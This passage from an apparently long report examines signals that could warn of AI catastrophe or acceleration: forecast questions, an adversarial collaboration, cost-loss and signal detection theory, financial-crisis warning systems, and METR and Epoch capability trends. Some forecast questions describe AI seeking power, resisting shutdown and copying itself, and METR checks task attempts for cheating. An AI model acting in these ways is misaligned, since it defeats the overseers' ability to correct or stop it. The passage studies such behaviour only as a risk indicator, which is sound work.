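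Most of the superforecasters' questions did worse than that. The table lists the five most informative ones, followed by three others that might have seemed important. The multiplier is the forecast of extinction after a "yes" divided by the forecast before it. When the forecast is very low, the multiplier almost equals the likelihood ratio.

| Event | By | Average probability | Average multiplier | Uncertainty removed |
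|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
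| Experts conclude that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, the subject of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

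McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two public forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). A popular question about language models playing chess scored 0.00 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the method, because people on these sites often choose a question for its own interest rather than for what else it might predict.

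The ranking within the table is far less reliable. One respondent gave the second event a probability of 0.5 per cent but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. For that person, the question removed 25 per cent of the uncertainty. For the other seven, it removed about half a per cent on average. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. Until the questions resolve, nobody can check whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted.

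The researchers also put up to six of the questions to each of 11 experts who were more worried about AI. Their favourite question for 2030 was again the one about people losing access to things such as money and voting. On average, a question for 2030 removed only 0.63 per cent of these experts' uncertainty, while a question for 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9 per cent, so the answers most informative to them might come too late to act on.

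A follow-up survey shows how much the evidence from alarming events can overlap. Seven superforecasters considered four of the events together. If the deaths and the pathogen finding both occurred, their average forecast of extinction would rise from 0.94 to 6.21 per cent, a factor of 6.6. If AI also cut people off from essential services and developers had to shut down a power-seeking system, the forecast would be 10.7 times the original. Those two extra events therefore multiplied the forecast by only about 1.6. In the earlier survey, their separate multipliers were 13 and 2.4, although the 13 came mainly from one respondent and the two surveys averaged the answers differently.

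The public can now forecast four of the questions, alone and in combination with extinction, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Evidence for people who disagree

A signal can also help settle a dispute, but only if the two sides assign it different probabilities or would react to it differently. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such signals in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

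Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds by 2030, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

The median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned. Even this slight convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the growing response to AI from governments and the public. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

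The best near-term question for bringing sceptics and concerned participants closer together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their typical forecasts from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

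Bayes' rule helps explain why the effect is so small. The median sceptic would raise their forecast only from 0.1 to 1 per cent after such a finding, even though that implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, five times that of the jump in the worked example. The median sceptic also gave the finding only a 1 per cent chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 per cent chance and would have kept their forecast at 25 per cent if it came true, since it would only confirm what they already expected.

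Six questions changed neither group's median forecast. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast before. Another was whether AI alone would write successful phone apps and academic review articles, and a third was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

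Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group wanted to know whether leading AI safety researchers would become less worried. This is a reasonable way to learn about evidence that nobody can yet name, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. If superforecasters become more worried because of a METR finding, a sceptic who has already taken that finding into account should not also give full weight to the superforecasters' change of mind.

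Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found no stronger questions. There may be better ones that nobody thought of, and seven years of evidence may be of little help in predicting the following seventy. The participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same words. If a question asked about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person might picture a system defying a government, and a sceptic a trivial incident that technically met the definition. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. This would at least show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

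These results concern catastrophe, but a question that doesn't help predict catastrophe may still be informative about transformative AI. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Several years of unusually fast economic growth might be strong evidence for the earlier date, even if they did little to settle whether AI will destroy humanity.

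## When a signal justifies an alarm

A government needs more than a probability to decide whether to act. A 30 per cent chance of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella but a poor one to cancel a wedding. The decision also depends on how burdensome the precaution is, how much harm it would prevent, and how often the indicator is wrong.

### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, whose operators had to decide whether a faint mark on the screen was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists later used it to study perception, and doctors used it to assess diagnostic tests. It treats an observer's ability to tell a signal from noise and their readiness to report one as separate things. In wartime, a sentry may lower the threshold for raising the alarm and so respond to fainter sounds than in peacetime, but will also raise more false alarms, because the sentry's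 hearing hasn't improved.

The theory describes any alarm threshold by two rates:

- The hit rate is the share of events that an alarm precedes, or hits / (hits + misses).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which an alarm sounds, or false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences).

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting the first against the second for every possible threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the point where the alarm never sounds and both rates are zero to the point where it always sounds and both are 100 per cent. An indicator unrelated to the event produces a straight diagonal line between these points, and a better indicator produces a curve further above the diagonal. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, so an analyst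 who wants more hits without more false alarms needs a better indicator.

Suppose an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening this year, and an indicator has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. In 1,000 such years, the event would happen 50 times, and an alarm would precede 40 of them. There would also be 95 false alarms in the other 950 years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct, so after an alarm, the event has about a 30 per cent chance of happening.

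Seven alarms in ten are therefore false, even though only 10 per cent of uneventful years produce a false alarm. These two figures are easy to confuse, but they differ widely because uneventful years outnumber eventful ones by 19 to 1. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since the event follows in only 10 of the 865 years without one, or 1.2 per cent.

### Weighing the cost against the loss

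Weather forecasters use a simple rule to decide whether a warning is worth acting on. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor party can hire a tent at a cost *C*, and would lose *L* if it rained and there was no tent. If the probability of rain is *p*, going without a tent costs *pL* on average. Hiring one costs *C* whatever the weather. The organiser should therefore hire the tent if

*p* > *C*/*L*.

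The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. If the precaution costs 10 and the loss would be 100, the ratio is 10 per cent. In the example above, the probability is 30 per cent after an alarm and 1.2 per cent without one, so it makes sense to take the precaution only after an alarm.

Acting only when an alarm sounds costs 2.35 a year on average. Alarms sound in 13.5 per cent of years, so precautions cost an average of 1.35 a year. The event arrives without warning in 1 per cent of years, which adds an average of 1. Never acting would cost 5 a year and always acting would cost 10, so acting on alarms costs the least even though most of them are false.

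The calculation assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss. If it averts only a share *a*, the rule becomes *p* > *C*/(*aL*), and the average annual costs change:

| Policy | Averts all of the loss | Averts half | Averts a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always act | 10 | 12.5 | 13.75 |
| Act on alarms | 2.35 | 4.35 | 5.35 |

Acting on alarms still saves a little if the precaution averts half the loss. If it averts a quarter, acting is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 40 per cent, and an alarm raises it only to 30 per cent. To break even, a precaution must avert about 34 per cent of the loss. Anyone who proposes to act on a warning therefore needs evidence that the response works, as well as evidence about the indicator.

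The same reasoning shows where to set the alarm threshold. The next table gives four points on one ROC curve, with a precaution that costs 10 and averts the whole loss. (The curve assumes that readings follow bell curves of equal width in eventful and uneventful years.)

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Chance of the event after an alarm | Annual cost if the loss is 100 | Annual cost if the loss is 1,000 |
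|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 69% | 3.21 | 29.31 |
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 2.35 | 11.35 |
| 20% | 90% | 19% | 2.85 | 7.35 |
| 40% | 97% | 11% | 4.44 | 5.79 |

Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 10 per cent would catch five more events in 1,000 years but add 100 alarms, which would cost 1,000 in precautions. Catching those five events would save only 500 if each event costs 100, but 5,000 if each costs 1,000.

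A larger loss therefore justifies a more sensitive alarm, but it can also make the alarm unnecessary. When the loss is 1,000, always taking the precaution costs 10 a year, less than the 11.35 the original threshold would cost. The cost-loss ratio is then 1 per cent, and the event has a 1.2 per cent chance even when the alarm is silent, so the precaution is worth taking either way. In general, an alarm can change a decision only if the cost-loss ratio lies between the probability of the event after silence and its probability after an alarm. The precaution is always worth taking if the ratio is below that range and never worth taking if it is above.

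### Warnings of financial crises

Economists who study financial crises have enough past cases to count their forecasting errors. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a system that treats an indicator reading beyond a set threshold as a warning of a currency crisis within 24 months. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tests that system.

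The original sample had 76 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. For each month, Kaminsky and her co-authors took a weighted average of the fall in a country's currency and the fall in its foreign reserves. They counted a crisis when this average was more than three standard deviations above its mean. They tracked 15 monthly indicators, including exports, share prices and interest rates.

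Each threshold was a percentile of an indicator's readings in a given country. If the percentile for credit growth was 80, for example, the alarm sounded whenever credit growth was in the highest fifth of its readings. For each indicator, the economists chose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio and used it for every country. This ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, the inverse of an alarm's likelihood ratio. The best indicator, the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19, so an alarm was about five times as likely before a crisis as at other times.

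This rule ignores how much harm each type of error causes. In the table of thresholds above, the strictest threshold has the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, but it misses more than half of all events and is not the least harmful choice for either size of loss.

Kaminsky and her co-authors found 12 indicators that did better than chance. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the analysis on the same countries and years, only eight of the 12 did. They suggest that revisions to the published data may explain part of the difference.

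They mainly tested whether the system would have warned of the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995, because in April 1997 nobody could yet have known whether a crisis would follow a later reading within 24 months. They then combined the indicators into one probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with less noise, and calculated it for 23 countries in each of the next 20 months. A crisis followed within 24 months in 122 of the 460 cases.

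| Alarm if the estimated probability exceeds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 15% | 63% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.3% | 17% |

With the lower threshold, a crisis followed in 37 per cent of cases with an alarm and 24 per cent of cases without one. Under the cost-loss rule, these alarms could have helped only people whose cost-loss ratio was between 24 and 37 per cent. The forecasts were statistically significantly better than guesswork, but a single crisis could account for up to 20 of the 122 cases, so there were far fewer separate crises than cases.

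Throughout 1996 the estimated risk stayed below 17 per cent in Thailand and Indonesia, which both had a crisis the next year. It stayed above 30 per cent in Brazil and the Philippines, which did not have one by the system's definition. Adding two measures that economists already considered important, the current account balance and the ratio of money to reserves, raised the hit rate only to 32 per cent.

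Berg and Pattillo also tested two rival models, and neither beat guesswork. One had explained 69 per cent of the variation in how severely the 1994–95 crisis affected 20 countries, but its most successful version explained 5 per cent of the variation in 1997. A model with many adjustable parts can fit a few past crises closely without capturing anything that will recur.

The later crises may also have had different causes. Many analysts blamed the Asian crisis on weak bank supervision and corruption, for which there was little data. A good indicator can also stop working once economists publish it, because governments may react to its warnings and prevent the crises.

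Berg and Pattillo replaced the threshold alarms with a statistical model that used the indicator readings themselves, and it generally forecast better. They found little evidence that crossing a particular threshold is especially significant. That is a reason to publish a probability instead of a single alarm, so that each reader can apply their own cost-loss ratio.

Banking crises are rarer than currency crises and harder to define. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, therefore studied a more common event, a boom in share and property prices that does serious economic damage. Such booms precede most banking crises, though many booms do not lead to one. They looked at 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 and counted a boom as costly if economic growth over the next three years fell at least three percentage points short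 of its potential. Of the booms they found, 29 were costly, 16 were not, and 15 could not be classified because they were too recent or otherwise lacked data.

They tested 89 indicators on the 24 costly booms that fell between 1979 and 2002. Instead of the noise-to-signal ratio, they minimised

loss = *θ* × (share of events missed) + (1 − *θ*) × (false-alarm rate),

where *θ* is between 0 and 1 and shows how much the policymaker minds a miss compared with a false alarm. The cost-loss rule is a special case. In the worked example, missing every event would cost 4.5 a year more than perfect foresight, and a false alarm in every uneventful year would cost 9.5, so *θ* is 4.5/14, or 0.32. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, *θ* rises to 0.84.

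The best indicator for a policymaker who minds both errors equally was the global private credit gap, which measures how far lending to households and firms, relative to GDP, is above its trend. It had a hit rate of 82 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 32 per cent for booms starting within six quarters. Using it halved the policymaker's loss, from 0.5 with no indicator to 0.25. When the policymaker minded one error much more than the other (*θ* of 0.2 or 0.8), the best indicator reduced the loss only from 0.20 to 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. A policymaker who cares mostly about one kind of error gains little from an alarm, because never acting or always acting already avoids that error.

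Alessi and Detken thought most central bankers minded false alarms more than missed crises. The public would blame a central bank that ended a boom because of a false alarm, and might blame it even if the alarm was correct, since nobody would see the crisis that the bank had prevented.

The results for 2005 to 2007, just before the global financial crisis, were inconsistent. One version of the credit gap crossed its threshold in seven of the 11 quarters up to the third quarter of 2007. Another, which differed only in how it treated past deviations from trend, never did. Both had performed well on earlier booms, so someone watching at the time would have had little reason to prefer the one that turned out to be right. Each threshold also depended on a percentile chosen with knowledge of every boom up to 2002. *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*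 (Alessi and Detken, 2011), the published article, again ranks the global private credit gap among the best indicators.

### What is different about AI

Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so nobody can count how often an indicator correctly warns of it. False alarms are easier to count, at least for earlier decades. A rule that would have raised an alarm when Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 would have produced at least one false alarm. More recent alarms can't be judged yet, just as Berg and Pattillo could not have used readings from the last 24 months.

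Researchers could follow Alessi and Detken and study a more common event instead, such as a sharp rise in the length of tasks AI can complete, or an accident that forces a company to withdraw a model. They could then count hits and false alarms within a few years. However, an indicator might predict sudden improvements in AI systems well without showing whether those improvements would transform the economy.

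The cost-loss rule is also harder to defend when a loss is irreversible. An average cost of 2.35 a year is a natural guide for someone who faces the same decision many times and can recover from a bad year. A society that suffers a permanent catastrophe can't make up the loss in later years. It can still compare expected costs beforehand, but it must decide whether to accept a small chance of ruin in return for a lower average cost. Using the rule means accepting that trade. After such a catastrophe, nobody can use the miss to improve the alarm.

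False alarms can also do harm. If a government delays a useful AI system, the cost of the precaution, *C*, includes everything people would have gained from the system, such as earlier treatment for a disease. *C* can therefore be much larger than the government's own spending.

A false alarm may also make people less willing to respond to the next one. In the worked example, a false alarm occurs in 9.5 per cent of years, and acting on alarms saves 2.65 a year compared with never acting. To cancel that saving, the damage to credibility would have to cost about 28 per false alarm, nearly three times as much as the precaution. But if people came to ignore half of all alarms, the average annual cost would rise from 2.35 to 3.68. People could easily reach that point before the first correct alarm, because the example has more than two false alarms for every correct one.

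### The evidence dilemma

Governments take a risk if they wait for better evidence before acting. At the request of the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts reviewed research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Their report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems are becoming more capable quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge, according to a passage reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026). Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* says that acting too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while acting without sound technical understanding may produce badly designed measures.

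The cost-loss model can express this trade-off. Suppose a government waits until its indicator has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but by then the precaution averts only half of the loss. Its average annual cost is then 3.29, compared with 2.35 if it acts earlier on the weaker evidence. Waiting would have a lower average cost only if the late precaution still averted at least 70 per cent of the loss. The decision therefore depends on how quickly the precaution loses its effect as well as on the quality of the evidence.

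Evidence may also fail to improve with time. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that pre-release tests do not always predict a system's real-world behaviour, and that developers often keep key information to themselves. A government that waits without securing better tests or more disclosure could lose lead time and gain little. Acting can also be a mistake, because a badly designed measure may avert too little of the loss to be justified, even if the alarm is correct.

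### Deciding without a track record

Experts can estimate the error rates when past cases are lacking, but their estimates will usually differ. Suppose they range from 50 to 90 per cent for the hit rate, from 5 to 40 per cent for the false-alarm rate, and from 1 to 20 per cent for the chance of the event this year. After an alarm, the probability of the event could then be anything from 1 to 82 per cent.

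Such a wide range would justify precautions with a cost-loss ratio below 1 per cent and rule out those with a ratio above 82 per cent, but most serious proposals probably lie between the two. The organisers could narrow the range by giving more weight to experts who had accurately estimated the error rates of indicators for more common events. But someone good at predicting next year's test scores may still be poor at predicting an economic transformation.

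Officials can also use a range for the cost-loss ratio. Suppose they agree that a precaution costs 10 but not whether the loss would be 100 or 1,000. The ratio is then between 1 and 10 per cent. With the original indicator, an alarm means a probability of 30 per cent, so both sides would act on it and would disagree only about whether to act without one. If the precaution cost 200, they would disagree about the alarm itself. Those who expect a loss of 1,000 would act on it, while those who expect a loss of 100 would not, because the precaution would cost more than the loss.

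This method fails if someone treats the loss as infinite, as people sometimes do with human extinction. The cost-loss ratio is then zero, and any precaution is worthwhile at any probability above zero. That could justify both halting AI to prevent one catastrophe and accelerating it to prevent another. The range needs an upper limit on the loss, and people who disagree about the value of future generations will not easily agree on one.

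Minimax regret avoids probabilities altogether. The regret of a decision is the difference between its cost and that of the best decision in hindsight. The decision-maker finds the greatest possible regret of each option and picks the option for which it is smallest. With a precaution that costs 10 and averts a loss of 100, the regrets are:

| Decision | Event happens | Event does not happen | Greatest regret |
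|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not act | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Acting has the smaller maximum regret. With only these two options, minimizing maximum regret always means taking a precaution that costs less than half the loss it averts.

The rule is attractive when nobody can justify a probability estimate, but it gives the same answer whether the chance of the event is one in two or one in a billion. Taken literally, it also makes the indicator useless, because no reading could change the decision.

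The rule's recommendation can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the precaution costs 40. The greatest regret is 40 for acting and 60 for not acting, so the rule recommends acting. Now suppose the government could also speed up AI development, which would bring a gain of 30 if the event did not happen and cost 200 if it did. The greatest regret would rise to 70 for acting, because of the missed gain, stay at 60 for not acting, and be 160 for speeding up. The rule would then recommend not acting, only because the government had considered an option that it rejects.

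A more practical response to uncertain error rates is to reduce the loss from each false alarm. Suppose officials can review the original precaution after three months and cancel it if the alarm proves false, which cuts the loss from a false alarm from 10 to 2.5. The average annual loss then falls from 2.35 to 1.64, even though the indicator is no more accurate. This works only if three months are enough to reveal the error and the people who imposed the precaution are willing to lift it.

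## Telling a real change of pace from noise and faulty tests

An alarm threshold is useful only if the measurement behind it is reliable. People who think AI progress is accelerating usually point to METR's time horizon or to the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Both measures have risen faster since 2024. It is harder to tell whether they sped up again in 2026, because the evidence comes from a few models that can already do most of the tasks in the tests.

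### How the two measures work

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

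1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.

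The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *b* shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the system succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. The tasks are nearly all technical, and the people METR timed were new to them, as a freelance contractor would be, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything an employee does in four hours.

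Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI, deals with the problem that no single test stays useful for long. An easy test can't distinguish between strong models, and a hard one can't distinguish between weak ones. The index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the underlying method, item response theory, for a smaller index of mathematics tests. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

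σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best match all the answers. On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

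Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch rescales the results to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody knows whether a point on such a scale always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If it doesn't, the line on a graph can get steeper even when AI is improving at a steady rate.

### How the starting date changes the trend

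In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on the year the trend began. The last two columns show what each trend implies for the year after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
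| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Someone who tries many starting dates and reports the steepest trend will tend to find an acceleration even when there is none, because some stretch of noisy data is always steeper than the average. But there was a separate reason to start in 2024, because OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that year. Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that reasoning models may explain the faster growth.

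The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though it was measuring mostly the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new tasks better overall but says they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

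The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six. The trends since 2023 and since 2024 therefore both begin in the range where progress is easier, which could explain part of their speed, but it can't explain growth since early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour.

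Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks affect the trend less than they affect any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took into account that METR's human times are uncertain and that some people failed the tasks. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. The slope would change, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then underestimate the length of those tasks compared with the easier ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

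Even a real acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it became a large part. The post therefore predicts a return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027. By then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have made horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

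### How long two trends take to separate

Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and begins to double every four. After *m* months, it will exceed the old trend by a factor of

2^(*m*/4 − *m*/7) = 2^(3*m*/28).

The old and new trends differ by a factor of two a little over nine months after the change of pace. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two either side of the estimate. A single model released nine months after the change would therefore be only just distinguishable from the old trend.

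Testing more models helps, but less than their number suggests, because every model attempts largely the same tasks. The intervals show how much an estimate might change if METR drew an entirely new set. If the current tasks happen to suit AI, all the horizons will be too long, and averaging over more models will not correct the error. But an error that all models share partly cancels out when METR compares one model with another.

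Checking more often doesn't remove the delay either, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst checks one indicator every quarter, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent over a year (1 − 0.9⁴) and 88 per cent over five years. With four unrelated indicators, it is 81 per cent in one year. To keep the yearly chance for one indicator at 10 per cent, the quarterly chance would have to be 2.6 per cent.

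Statisticians call the problem of spotting a change while data are still arriving sequential detection. The best-known method is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After each reading, the analyst calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + *x* − *k*),

where *x* is the amount by which the reading exceeds the old trend, in standard errors, and *k* is an allowance for noise. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a fixed threshold. Readings near the old trend keep the sum close to zero, but a series of slightly high readings adds up.

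The next table applies the test to the change from seven months to four, with *k* set at 0.5. A factor of two at 95 per cent confidence corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. The table shows the average path, without noise.

| Months after the change | Horizon relative to old trend | Excess in standard errors | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
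| 9 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 2.36 |
| 12 | 2.44 | 2.57 | 4.43 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds after nine months and, by a standard approximation, goes off falsely about once every ten years with quarterly readings. Raising the threshold to 4 delays the alarm to a year but reduces false alarms to about one every 85 years.

The test is most useful for smaller changes. If the doubling time fell only from seven months to five and a half, the sum would pass 2 after 18 months. A rule that judged each reading separately, with the same yearly chance of a false alarm, would take 27 months.

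These false-alarm rates hold if the errors are independent and the analyst knows the old trend exactly, but neither is true of AI. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, and when METR changes its tasks, the analyst must recalculate the old trend and restart the sum.

### Epoch's test of the 2024 acceleration

Another way to test for a change of pace is to ask which curve best predicts results it has not yet seen. A close fit to past data is not enough, as the models of currency crises showed. In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this test to four measures:

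- the ECI, from March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon;
- the mathematics index, which combines several tests;
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. One had a single bend at whatever date fitted best, and another had separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. The other five curved upwards, and the most extreme of them, a hyperbola, would reach infinity on a particular date.

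The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its prediction errors for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, they chose error over the next six months as the main criterion. They prepared the data in four ways, for example by including only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies. To test each ranking, they removed single models or short blocks of time and checked whether a different curve came first.

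The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine an exact rate of growth. On WeirdML a single straight line predicted best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a bend reliably.

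This is good evidence that progress on these tests accelerated in 2024, and the result held for all four ways of preparing the data. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time as they introduced reasoning models. Epoch also separated reasoning models from other models with hindsight, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have used that distinction.

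The three measures are also not fully independent. They mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works especially well. Epoch warns that AI progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

### Why one striking model was not enough

In early 2026 progress seemed to speed up again. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two, but outside estimates on Epoch's index put it roughly on trend.

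In May 2026, Todd argued that it was too early to call this an acceleration. He considered four explanations for the high score:

- it was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the ECI;
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power and could not keep increasing it at that rate;
- the model had learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its errors, that would help it with ever longer tasks;
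- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could progress three times as fast.

Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. He also doubted that AI had helped researchers enough to explain the score.

Todd's argument is persuasive because he named observations that could change his mind. He estimated that Mythos should have an 80 per cent time horizon of about six hours if Anthropic's index was right, compared with one hour for Opus 4.6. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows Mythos at four hours. That is less than Todd's estimate but still two doublings in about two months, when a trend of doubling every four months would have produced half a doubling.

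This second measurement makes a fluke less likely, but it can't rule out an unusually large training run, which would raise a model's scores on most tests at once. So Todd also wanted to see whether the next one or two major releases were above trend. If Mythos was a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If the pace had changed, they should rise further and further above the old trend.

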